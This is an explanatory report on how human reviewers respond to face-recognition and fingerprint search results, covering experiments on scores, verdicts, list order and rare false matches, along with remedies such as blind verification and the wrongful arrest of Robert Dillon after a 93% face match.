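Fingerprint examiners usually receive candidates in order of score. Stewart and Kukucka summarise a 2012 experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues ran real database searches and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, add that fingerprint operators make more false matches at the top of such lists and miss more true ones further down.

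Favouring the top-ranked candidate usually works when the right person is in the database, since a good algorithm nearly always ranks that person first. It fails when the person is absent and a stranger is ranked first.

Long lists of 100 faces led both experienced and inexperienced reviewers to make more false alarms, decide more slowly and feel less confident. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson found this in 2018, according to Ng's 2024 University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Optimizing face-matching with artificial intelligence (AI) through trust calibration*.

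### Random scores and random criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka recruited 149 American adults online to act as face examiners. Each did two searches, with real surveillance pictures of the suspects and three candidates per search. The researchers had found the candidates by searching the internet for similar-looking people, so all of them were presumably innocent and any choice of a candidate was a mistake. In one search, the candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, each had a line of biography saying that he had earlier convictions for similar crimes, was already in prison when the crime took place, or had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and biographies to faces at random. Participants rated each face's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then chose the man they thought had committed the crime or "none of them".

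| Shown beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Earlier convictions | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares count only people who chose somebody, 110 in the score search and 84 in the biography search. The scores changed people's similarity ratings but not whom they chose. The biographies had only a small effect on the ratings (the overall test just missed significance, at p = 0.058), but the man with the convictions got about half the choices.

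Stewart and Kukucka offer several explanations for the split, but their design can't distinguish between them. The faces were all White in the score search and all Black in the biography search, and 69% of the participants were White. People find faces of other ethnic groups harder to match, and harder judgements are more open to bias. A biography may also sway people more than a score does.

The wording of the question may also matter. Participants had to say who committed the crime, and a record of similar crimes is some evidence of guilt, regardless of facial resemblance. A participant could have picked the convict without thinking he looked most like the suspect, which would explain a large effect on choices and a small one on ratings.

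The null result for scores doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because with 110 choices each share has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. All three scores were also high, and a list with a 98 and a 40 might have swayed more people. The first face on the page always had the 98 and the last always had the 84, so some of the difference in ratings could come from position instead of score.

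The participants were not very attentive either. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one error in a check of what they had read, but only 21 of the 149 would have passed, so they kept everyone. Inattention might explain why the man in prison did no worse than the man from the Coast Guard. Some participants may have noticed that he was in prison but missed the date that gave him an alibi.

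The real perpetrator was never among the candidates, so the experiment can't show whether accurate scores would have helped people find him. Professional examiners tend to be more cautious than novices, but irrelevant information can still influence them. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2006 study in which Dror and David Charlton gave fingerprint examiners prints they had judged before and told them that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

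### A score or a verdict

There is disagreement over whether an operator should see the score itself or only "match" or "no match". Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, argue for showing the score. They recruited Londoners online to judge 160 pairs of male faces, of which only 16 were mismatches, because impostors are rare at real checkpoints. Participants judged each pair alone, then saw the software's output and judged it again. One group of 54 saw a score from 0 to 1 with a match threshold of 0.5, and another of 56 saw only the verdict. The software was right on every pair, and the researchers told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

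Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the group with verdicts was more inclined to answer "same", which led to more errors on the mismatches, the pairs that matter most at a border. In the group with scores, confidence rose most for the matching pairs that the software rated most alike (a correlation of 0.68) and changed little for pairs near the threshold. The verdict group's confidence rose equally for all pairs, so these participants were too sure about the doubtful ones. Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the score.

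The verdicts might not have caused the bias, because a third group of 111 people who saw no software output answered "same" about as readily as the verdict group. The scores therefore seem to have reduced a bias that people already had when nine pairs in ten matched. The software made no mistakes, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a score is wrong.

Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people in Germany the verdicts of a program that was right on about 93% of pairs, and in half the trials added the similarity percentage. Showing the percentage raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and made people more certain of their answers. It did not improve accuracy on the pairs the program got wrong, although the percentages for those pairs tended to lie near the cut-off and could have served as a warning. Participants were about 29 percentage points less accurate on those pairs than on the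 others, whether or not they saw the similarity percentage.

Kokje and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Mueller's to whether the score appeared with a verdict. They suggest that a score shown with a verdict may act as extra support for it, while a score shown alone makes people weigh the evidence. This fits *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), which, according to Mueller and colleagues, found no benefit from adding a similarity value to a verdict. But the studies also differed in the share of mismatches and the accuracy of the software, so the explanation is still a guess.

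Ng found that showing a score on its own can worsen judgement if the software is poor. In a pilot with 32 students, those who saw only a dissimilarity score for each pair were worse at telling matches from mismatches than those who saw no software output. The program's area under the curve on these photographs was 0.74, meaning that it rated a random matching pair as more alike than a random mismatched pair 74% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The students also had only brief instructions, and a score that rises as faces become less alike is easy to read backwards.

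Ng then gave 36 people "same" or "different" labels with and without the dissimilarity score. On matching pairs with the right label, accuracy was 85% in both conditions. With the wrong label, it was 55% with the score and 57% without. The score also didn't change how much people trusted the label. The roughly 30-point gap between right and wrong labels probably exaggerates the label's effect, because Ng put the wrong labels on the pairs that the software rated least alike. Those pairs may have been harder for people too.

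### Advice that is wrong or overstated

Kokje and colleagues tested whether people rely on a system according to its stated reliability. The 94 university participants judged four blocks of 48 pairs, one without advice and three with it. All the advice came from the same program, but the researchers presented it as three different programs, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy.

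People did better with the advice than without it when they believed the program was 95% accurate or knew nothing about its accuracy, but performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of advice. Participants tended to accept wrong advice from the "95%" program and reject right advice from the "70%" one, but this could be chance. Each block had only three or four wrong verdicts, too few to detect a moderate effect. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that displaying an accuracy figure corrects people's reliance on the software.

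Experience with accurate labels seems to influence people more than instructions to ignore them. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann in which labels influenced participants even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. After a round with feedback in which every label was right, participants relied on the labels more and made more errors when later labels were wrong. An operator whose software has been right for months is in a similar position.

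Pearson and colleagues asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated and gave them guidance that was right exactly half the time. Some believed the guidance came from an AI, and others believed it came from humans. People agreed with the guidance more often when it was right, and the researchers conclude that participants used it strategically.

Agreeing more often with correct guidance doesn't show that people relied on it, because someone who ignored the guidance and judged two-thirds of the faces correctly would do the same. Total agreement is a better measure. Anyone who ignored the guidance would agree with it on an average of 40 of the 80 faces, but people agreed with the AI guidance on 48.4 and the human guidance on 46.9. Guidance no better than chance therefore swayed perhaps seven or eight answers in 80. The difference between the two sources wasn't significant,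 but among people given AI guidance, those with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones.

### Hiding the score

The most cautious remedy that Stewart and Kukucka propose is to hide the scores and biographies and put the candidates in random order. There is a strong case for hiding the biographies. If a reviewer lets a criminal record influence a match decision, the investigator receives a "match" that already reflects the record, and may then count the record again as separate evidence.

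A good score is usually more informative than the reviewer's opinion, which is the objection to hiding it. Suppose a candidate had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a match before the search, and its calibrated score raises that to 50%. At the rates in Howard's experiment, a "same" answer from a reviewer who has not seen a label raises the chance to 79%, compared with 74% if the reviewer has seen a "same" label. If the agency discards the score and relies on the reviewer's answer alone, the chance is only 0.4%. Hiding the score from the reviewer therefore gains five percentage points, but only if the agency still combines the score with the reviewer's answer.

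An agency can avoid this loss by hiding the score only from the reviewer. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners decide without seeing the algorithm's result and a third party then combines the two. They add that earlier work has shown gains from this. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, as in the example, gives a somewhat optimistic result, because people and software tend to find the same pairs difficult. The next section covers how accurate the combination is in practice.

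Not all the experiments favour hiding the score, even from the reviewer. Mueller's participants made better use of a score than of a verdict, so if an operator must see some output from the software, an accurate score is probably the better choice.

### Recording a judgement before the score appears

A compromise is to delay showing the score. Dror and Kukucka have developed a general procedure for this, called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners never see irrelevant information, and they see relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible and record its effect. In a face search, the operator would compare the photographs and write down a decision before seeing the score, then record any change to that decision. Stewart and Kukucka concede that this would not necessarily prevent bias, but the record would let a supervisor see when a score had reversed a judgement.

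*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), by Kokje and other members of the same group, reports three further experiments on forms of delay. In one, participants saw the software's verdict only if they asked for it. In another, they could ask for a similarity rating. In the last, they judged the pair first and saw the verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. Participants followed wrong advice less often but also ignored right advice more often, so none of these arrangements changed overall accuracy significantly. Those who had judged the pair first were more confident in rejecting wrong advice.

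The better arrangement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Delay suits a police search of old footage, where a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion and nobody is waiting. It suits a passport desk less well, because a missed warning lets an impostor through and the officer has only a few seconds.

A score shown after the operator's first judgement may still influence first judgements on later pairs. In Mueller's experiment everyone judged each pair before seeing the output, but the verdict group's first judgements still shifted towards "same" within about the first 40 pairs. An operator who has seen hundreds of "match" verdicts may expect a match in the next comparison.

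Outside face matching, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, reports a similar trade-off. Teams that received algorithmic advice early made better predictions than teams that received it late, but they put less effort into working out the problem together.

### Shuffled lists and known-innocent faces

Shuffling the candidates removes the influence of the top position. Some fingerprint examiners have called for hidden scores and shuffled lists since at least 2023. Dror's experiment shows that rank sways examiners, but it used lists that looked ordinary, so it doesn't show how well examiners work when they know the order means nothing.

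Shuffling does little harm on a list of eight, because an operator can compare all eight faces. On a list of 200, like those of the New York police, it would put the likeliest candidate at a random position, and a reviewer might be tired before reaching it. An agency that shuffles should therefore shorten the list first. It could also keep the original order on file and show it after the operator has recorded a decision.

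Stewart and Kukucka also borrow from research on eyewitness line-ups. They suggest reminding operators that the person may not be on the list, and showing candidates one at a time so that operators don't simply pick the best match in the group. Howard and colleagues cite a mock line-up study in which people who saw faces one after another used a stricter criterion than people who saw them together. A stricter criterion means fewer false matches but more missed matches.

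A line-up has another safeguard that a candidate list lacks. The police know that most of the particular people in it are innocent, so they can tell when a witness wrongly picks one of them. Everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so a wrong choice looks the same as a right one. The list could include a few similar-looking people who had died before the crime. Suppose a list of eight includes two of them, and operators choose one of the two in 5% of searches for people who are not in the gallery. They would then be wrongly choosing one of the other six in about 15% of those searches. An agency could estimate its operators' error rate this way without knowing who committed any of the crimes, much as planted records are used to estimate error rates in linked files.

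The estimated error rate will be too low if the planted faces look less like the probe than the software's own wrong candidates do, because operators will reject them easily. Having the software pick the planted faces doesn't fully solve this, since people and software judge similarity differently. The correlation between the two was only about 0.5 in Mueller's data, and the researchers warn that line-ups built by an algorithm could be unfair. Planted faces also make the list longer. Stewart and Kukucka propose using planted faces but don't test them.

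### Counts in place of scores

Thompson and Schumann's first experiment directly tested replacing a probability with a count. The count nearly eliminated the prosecutor's fallacy, but it led students to give too little weight to good evidence. A similar note on a face match ("about 12 other people in this database would score as high") might cause an officer to dismiss a lead worth an hour's work.

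The students saw a count of strangers who would match. An officer with a candidate needs to know how often candidates like this one turn out to be right, for example "of the last 200 candidates with a score in this range, 30 were the right person". This figure already includes the base rate, so the officer does not have to transpose a probability or supply prior odds. It also keeps the information that would be lost if the score were hidden. Neither of Thompson and Schumann's experiments tested this format, so it is uncertain whether officers would use it better than the students used their count.

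As with any calibration, the count would have to come from searches with similar photographs and faces from the same population group. To get the numbers, an agency would have to follow up its own searches and record who was really in each picture.

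## Whether human review catches the system's false matches

An innocent person becomes a suspect through a face search only if the software returns them and the operator then accepts them as a match. When the person in the probe is not in the gallery, the false alarm rate of the whole process is therefore:

false alarm rate = FPIR × A

The operator's acceptance rate, A, is the share of searches returning only wrong people in which the operator accepted one of them. With a fixed-length list, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%, so the false alarm rate of the process equals A.

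A reviewer's error rate on random pairs of strangers is a poor guide to A, the rate at which the reviewer accepts the software's wrong candidates. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 pairs of ordinary strangers but 30% of pairs who look very alike, and 1 stranger in 10,000 closely resembles any given probe. In a test on random pairs, the reviewer would accept about 0.1%. But a gallery of a million people holds about 100 such look-alikes, and the software ranks them first. Nearly every wrong candidate the reviewer sees is then a look-alike, so A is about 30%. With an FPIR of 5%, the process produces a false match in 1.5% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery, or 1 in 67. Using the 0.1% figure for A would give 1 in 20,000.

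Raising the threshold lowers the false positive identification rate (FPIR) but probably raises A, the share of false matches that reviewers accept, because the wrong candidates that still get through look more like the probe. If a higher threshold cut the FPIR from 5% to 1% and raised A from 30% to 50%, the number of false matches that reviewers accept would fall to a third of its former level. It would fall to a fifth if A stayed at 30%.

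### Passport staff and lists of look-alikes

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how accurately people judge realistic candidate lists. The Australian Passport Office uses face search to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The researchers ran its software on real application photographs, and for each applicant it returned the eight most similar people from more than a million passport holders. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an earlier photograph of the applicant, taken six to ten years before on average. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

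In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second experiment compared 24 review officers, who check about 60 such lists a day at work, with 48 untrained people and seven facial examiners, who do detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases. Everybody had 18 seconds per list. The review officers were right on 48.1% of the lists, the untrained people on 47.6% and the examiners on 69.1%.

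The table gives these results per 100 lists of each kind. The figures are estimates based on the overall accuracy, the reported gaps between the groups and Grother's summary of the experiment.

| List and answer | Review officers and untrained people | Examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant on the list: picked the applicant | 48 | 66 |
| Applicant on the list: picked somebody else | 30 | 10 |
| Applicant on the list: said nobody matched | 22 | 24 |
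| Applicant not on the list: picked somebody | 53 | 28 |
| Applicant not on the list: said nobody matched | 47 | 72 |

A is about 53% for the review officers and 28% for the examiners. Half the lists contained the applicant, and 37% of the review officers' picks were right, compared with 63% of the examiners'. If only one list in ten had contained the applicant and both groups had behaved the same way, 9% of the review officers' picks and 20% of the examiners' would have been right.

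Human review also loses true matches. In a test with 1.6 million police photographs, this software put the right person in the top eight about 90% of the time. Multiplying that by the share of those cases in which reviewers pick the right person gives an overall identification rate of about 43% for review officers and 59% for examiners.

Age differences between the photographs explain some of the errors, but only on lists that contained the applicant. People also did badly on the other lists, which had no old photograph of the applicant to recognise. White and colleagues attribute this to the search, which found closer look-alikes among a million people than a researcher assembling a line-up by hand could. The error rate was 30% in an earlier experiment that used ten faces chosen by people and photographs taken on the same day.

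Another result supports this explanation. Participants did slightly better on non-Caucasian applicants (52.3% right) than on Caucasian ones (48.1%), mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more possible look-alikes for Caucasian applicants. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

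The experiment probably understates how well an office could do today. The researchers shuffled the candidates, so participants couldn't use the rank, and a current algorithm would put the right person first far more often. Ranking helps little, though, when the right person isn't among the candidates.

Longer lists give the operator more chances to accept a wrong face, as in the experiment by Heyer and colleagues with lists of 100 faces. If operators shown eight wrong faces accept one of them 53% of the time, the rate is about 9% per face. At that rate, they would accept a wrong face 85% of the time with twenty equally deceptive faces and 25% of the time with three. Changing the list length would have a smaller effect in practice, in both directions, because the software puts the most deceptive faces at the top.

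### Fingerprints that nearly match

Fingerprint examiners have the same problem and have measured it more directly. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, expect examiners to see more close non-matches (misleadingly similar prints from other people) because search systems return the closest prints from growing databases.

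Three groups of examiners have judged the same close non-match, and the third group also judged a new one.

| Who judged it | Pair | Wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 124 examiners (2013) | First pair | 11 (8.9%) |
| 29 experienced examiners | First pair | 3 (10.3%) |
| Examiners at 125 Chinese agencies | First pair | 17 of 107 (15.9%) |
| Examiners at 125 Chinese agencies | Second pair | 27 of 96 (28.1%) |

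The Chinese results come from Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu, who included both pairs in a mandatory proficiency test. Their abstract, reprinted in Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), gives 95% confidence intervals of 9.5% to 24.2% and 19.4% to 38.2% for the two error rates. They conclude that when the risk of close non-matches is high, a reported fingerprint identification may be much weaker evidence than people assume.

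Other tests found far lower rates. In a 2011 experiment, fingerprint examiners' overall false identification rate was 0.1%. Eldridge and colleagues cite a 2012 study that included five cases from a search of some 600 million fingerprint images, where the rate among 158 experts was 2.2%. The Chinese agencies may have been less accurate, but the difference between 8.9% and 15.9% on the first pair could be chance. A more likely reason for the gap between 0.1% and 28% is that a few pairs are very deceptive and most are not, even among the results of a large search. A is then an average over searches with very different risks, and a person whose print is one of the deceptive ones can face a high risk even when the average is low.

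### Reviewers who see the system's answer

Many agencies have the software decide first and ask a person to correct its mistakes. Carragher and Hancock tested this arrangement in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022), which reports five experiments with British volunteers recruited online. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with the line "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different". The answers came from a real neural network that had been right on all 168 pairs, but the researchers reversed some of them to create errors. In all but one experiment, the researchers told people exactly how accurate the system was.

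| System's accuracy | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6%, similarity value also shown | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9%, accuracy not disclosed | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5%, wrong only on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 90.5%, wrong only on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8%, accuracy not disclosed | 76.0% | 75.0% |

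Every accurate system improved people's judgements, but each was more accurate on its own than the people using it. In the first row, the system was wrong on two pairs out of 84, while the average person using it got about 14 wrong. Even if those 14 included both of the system's errors, the average person overruled about 12 of its 82 correct answers, or one in seven.

People in the same experiment also missed the system's mistakes. When it wrongly labelled photos of two different people as "same", accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than when people judged such pairs unaided.

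People should have had the best chance of improving on the system that was wrong only on easy pairs. Without help, between 89% and 99% of people had judged each of those pairs correctly, and Carragher and Hancock expected them to overrule the system's errors. If people had judged those pairs as accurately as they had without help and accepted the system's other answers, their overall accuracy would have been 99.6%. Their actual accuracy was 82.9%, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system got them wrong.

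More encouragingly, a system that was right little more than half the time did no measurable harm, even when people didn't know how bad it was, so they weren't following it blindly.

In a 2024 follow-up, people who said they trusted the system gained more accuracy from it overall but caught fewer of its errors. The 160 American participants worked with a system that was right on 95% of pairs, and their accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. The median gain was 10 percentage points for the 130 who said they trusted the system and 6.25 for the other 30. But on the two pairs the system got wrong, the trusting group was right 53% of the time and the others 67%. Without the system's answer, both groups had been right on about 78% of such pairs.

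Fifteen of the 160 participants got every pair right with the system's help, and 59 more matched or beat its 95% accuracy. These people were somewhat better than the rest without help, so an agency might be able to pick reviewers who improve on the software. It would have to test them on harder pairs first, because this test was easier than the researchers had intended.

How well human reviewers catch false matches depends heavily on the difficulty of the comparison. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) had people in five European countries judge 30 pairs of faces each. Participants gave an answer, saw the system's suggestion and similarity score, and could then change their answer.

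| System's accuracy | Normal pairs: before → after | Hard pairs: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

Although no agency would buy a system that is right 5% of the time, every candidate the software returns is wrong when the person in the probe isn't in the gallery, and the most similar ones are hard to reject. The lower right-hand cell is the closest to that situation, but it is indirect evidence. In that test, 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person, so the system's advice was mostly against true matches. Only 20 people took each version of the test.

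After the hard pairs, participants rated the 5% system about as useful as the 95% one. If reviewers can't tell good advice from bad, we shouldn't expect them to report that a system has started to fail.

### Two separate judgements and a rule

Combining people and software can work much better than having people review the system's matches. According to Carragher and Hancock, Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that combining human and algorithm judgements was more accurate than using either alone. The main difference is that this approach, called fusion, uses a fixed rule to take a weighted average of two judgements made independently.

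Signal detection theory, which the previous section introduced, gives an idea of the possible gain. If the person's impression and the algorithm's score are independent, the best weighted sum has a sensitivity of:

d′ = √(d′_person² + d′_algorithm²)

The system that erred on easy pairs had a d′ of 2.62, and the people who worked with it had a d′ of 1.58 alone. The formula gives a combined d′ of 3.06, which would raise accuracy from the system's 90.5% to about 93.7%. When the same people saw the system's answers and decided for themselves, their d′ was 2.27, lower than the system's own.

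The gain shrinks if people and software find the same pairs difficult. With a correlation of ρ between the two impressions, the best possible result is:

d′ = √[(d′_person² + d′_algorithm² − 2ρ × d′_person × d′_algorithm) / (1 − ρ²)]

Carragher and Hancock compared human accuracy on each pair with the real network's similarity score. The correlation was 0.56 for same-person pairs. For different-person pairs it was 0.27, in the direction that makes look-alikes hard for both people and the network. Using these correlations as ρ is only a rough approximation, but it gives a d′ of 2.62 for same-person pairs, which is no gain, and 2.77 for different-person pairs. Human review may therefore help more with false matches than with missed ones.

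Independence is probably only part of the explanation. Phillips and colleagues tested forensic examiners as well as students, while Carragher and Hancock tested volunteers who earned £2.50 each. A fixed rule also prevents people from giving their own opinion too much weight. An experiment that gave the same people both arrangements would separate these causes. Carragher and Hancock suggest such research and add that any rule would need a way for the operator to report an egregious error.

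In a candidate search, the operator's judgement can't be fully independent of the software's. Even an operator who doesn't see the score knows that the software picked these faces out of a million as possible matches.

### When false matches are rare

People find things less often when the things are rare, and this happens even to careful reviewers. Take someone as sensitive as the unaided volunteers in Howard's experiment (d′ = 1.39), who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The best criterion for that aim is:

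c = ln(share of different-person pairs / share of same-person pairs) / d′

| Different-person pairs among those reviewed | Share of them the reviewer accepts | All decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 24% | 76% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | 99% |

In the last row, the reviewer catches one false match in 200 and still has an excellent record. Real reviewers do shift, though probably less than the formula suggests. White and colleagues cite laboratory work on photo-ID checks in which people detected a smaller share of the mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched.

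Airport passport gates create such conditions. Carragher and Hancock report that the European border agency requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. Suppose a gate just meets both limits and one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor. Out of a million travellers, the gate sends about 50,000 genuine ones and about 100 impostors to an officer. The officer sees about 500 genuine travellers for every impostor, and accepting everyone would let in nearly all the impostors.

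In a candidate-list search, the right person is rarely on the list, so reviewers learn to answer that nobody matches. They accept fewer wrong people but miss more right ones. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The 53% acceptance rate in their experiment is therefore probably higher than the rate in daily passport work, where staff probably miss more fraud than the experiment suggests.

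Software that gets worse after a good start is another risk. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues let a system's accuracy fall from 95% to 50% and then to 5% within one session. On normal pairs, people's accuracy dropped from 71% to 67% after they saw its suggestions. In a group that was notified whenever the system changed, but not told whether the new system was better or worse, accuracy went from 70% to 69%. The difference is small for groups of 20, but a notice takes almost no effort to add.

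### A second reviewer

In blind verification, a second reviewer repeats the comparison without knowing what the first one decided. The 2011 fingerprint experiment supports this practice. Five examiners made false identifications, and the researchers found that independent examination of the same prints would have detected all of them. It would also have caught most of the missed matches, which were much more common, at 7.5%. Biometric Update's *New study has found that fingerprint examiners make extremely few errors* describes a later test of 109 examiners by a Miami-Dade team. After an independent reviewer checked their decisions, the examiners had no false identifications and missed 3% of true matches.

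A second examiner catches nearly all false matches only if different examiners make mistakes on different prints. If errors were scattered at a rate of 0.1%, two independent examiners would agree on the same false match about once in a million. But many examiners made the same mistake on the close non-matches in Koehler and Liu's test. Two independent examiners would both be wrong about 2.5% of the time on the first pair and 7.9% on the second. The second examiner would still stop 72% to 84% of the first one's errors, which is a large benefit but well below the 99.9% expected if errors were scattered.

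Requiring two people to agree also loses true matches. If each examiner independently misses 7.5% of them, both will confirm only about 86%. An agency can recover some of the lost matches by sending disagreements to a third person, or by averaging ratings instead of counting votes. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which the average of many people's face judgements beat the best individuals.

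A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's answer is less useful because knowing it makes them more likely to agree, just as a "same" label from a computer does. They may still catch a clerical mistake or an unreadable print, but an agency shouldn't count their agreement as independent evidence, particularly if they work for the first reviewer.

### Training and selection

Years on the job don't seem to make people better at matching faces. The review officers in White's experiment had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and the researchers found no relation between length of service and accuracy. In their daily work, officers seldom find out when they have accepted the wrong person or overlooked the right one.

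The examiners' lead of about 20 points shows that better performance is possible, but not how to produce it. There were only seven examiners, so the real lead could be from about 8 to 35 points. They had more training than the review officers, worked alongside other specialists and discussed their decisions. They may also have been better to begin with and stayed in the job for that reason. White and colleagues cite studies in which feedback and working in groups improved face matching, and others in which recommended training methods had no effect.

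The evidence for selecting reviewers by ability is firmer. Individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%, and such differences persist from one test to the next. An agency could test every applicant for a reviewing job on the kind of candidate list it uses, as White and colleagues propose. Grother's summary of the 2018 research supports testing individuals instead of relying on job titles, because forensic examiners, facial reviewers and super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces) were statistically indistinguishable as groups, and accuracy varied widely within each group.

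Eldridge and colleagues report that fingerprint examiners rarely see close non-matches in training or proficiency tests because such pairs are hard to find. To provide some, they collected about 5,500 marks from 100 volunteers and had police laboratories search several large databases for look-alikes, which yielded about 3,000 prints from other people. Because they knew who had left each mark, they knew the correct answer for every pair. Ten experts also listed warning signs, such as many ridge endings pointing in the same direction or a small feature that can be read in two ways. An ambiguous feature like this could have misled examiners in the Mayfield case, in which the FBI wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

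Practice on such pairs seems more promising than general instruction because it gives examiners feedback on the errors that matter. An agency could make similar pairs for faces by searching its own gallery with photos of volunteers who aren't in it and keeping the closest wrong candidates.

### Seeded test cases

An agency can also mix pairs with known answers into the daily work. White and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into candidate lists to measure how many of them reviewers miss, but didn't test the idea. To measure false acceptances, the agency would insert known non-matches instead.

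Suppose an office reviews 2,000 reported matches a year, of which ten are false. Adding 211 close non-matches would make one case in ten false. According to the criterion formula above, a reviewer trying to make as few mistakes as possible would then accept 81% of the false matches instead of nearly all of them. To lower that share to 24%, the office would have to add 1,980 close non-matches, nearly doubling its workload, and the reviewer would also reject about 485 of the 1,990 true matches.

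Seeding therefore mostly changes how readily reviewers say "same", unless they learn from the answers afterwards. Seeding is more useful for measuring A. If reviewers accept 57 of the 211 planted cases, A is about 27%, with a margin of error of six points. As with faces planted on a candidate list, the estimate is too low if the planted cases are too easy. Reviewers must also be unable to recognise the planted cases, for example by a missing case number.

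### What a person can still add

Grother considers current software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at a population group they don't know. He says people may still be better at recognizing faces they know well, telling apart twins and siblings in good photographs, and ruling out a match when a small feature such as a mole appears in only one image.

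For most other pairs, an ordinary reviewer's opinion is weak evidence against a good system. If 199 of every 200 reported matches are true, the odds that a match is right are 199 to 1. In Howard's experiment, people without labels answered "different" on 30% of the same-person pairs and 81% of the different-person pairs, a likelihood ratio of 0.37. That answer lowers the odds to about 74 to 1, so the match is still 98.7% likely to be right. A reviewer who can point to a scar that only one of the two people has gives much stronger evidence, provided the scar isn't new and the photograph is sharp enough to show it.

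Case facts can add more than another look at the photographs, because they don't depend on how similar the faces are. Suppose a candidate has a 9% chance of being the right person, or odds of 1 to 10. Suppose also that 60% of thieves in this kind of case live within ten miles of the shop, compared with 0.5% of the people in the gallery. If the candidate lives within ten miles, the likelihood ratio is 120 and the chance rises to 92%. If not, it falls to about 4%. An alibi that holds up reduces it to almost nothing, however high the face score was.

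Possible matches between twins need both a human comparison of the faces and a check against the facts of the case. NIST shows a false match, apparently between twins, with a score that fewer than one in two million comparisons of strangers would reach, and says that human comparison will be needed. Case facts help less than usual because twins share a birth date and often an address and a circle of friends. The reviewer has to look for small marks that differ between the twins, which shop cameras rarely record.

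## Arrests that followed face-search matches

Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after a face search returned the wrong person, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union filed in Florida for one of them, Robert Dillon. An arrest usually takes more than a false match and an operator who accepts it. In Dillon's case, a witness, a prosecutor and a judge also had a chance to stop the error. Most of what the public knows about these arrests comes from lawsuits, so many details below are allegations that no trial has tested.

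### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day a police officer played the security footage on the restaurant's computer and photographed the screen with his phone. The man's face in these photographs is blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe, but have not proved, that the face search used these photographs, although police could have taken a still from the video itself.

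A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the result to the investigator in Jacksonville Beach on 15 December. The investigator noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe that the email left out the other candidates and their scores, and included no warning that a match is only a lead.

The meaning of the 93% score is unknown because the software is unknown. In the first version of the lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the lawyers said that the sergeant had used FACES, a database run by another Florida sheriff. It held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs. In the July version, they no longer name the system and have dropped that sheriff as a defendant. If the sergeant did use FACES, and only one in a million images of strangers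 would score 93% or higher, the search would still be expected to find almost 40 such images.

The investigator phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, the investigator replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. According to the lawsuit, nobody looked for the scar in the footage.

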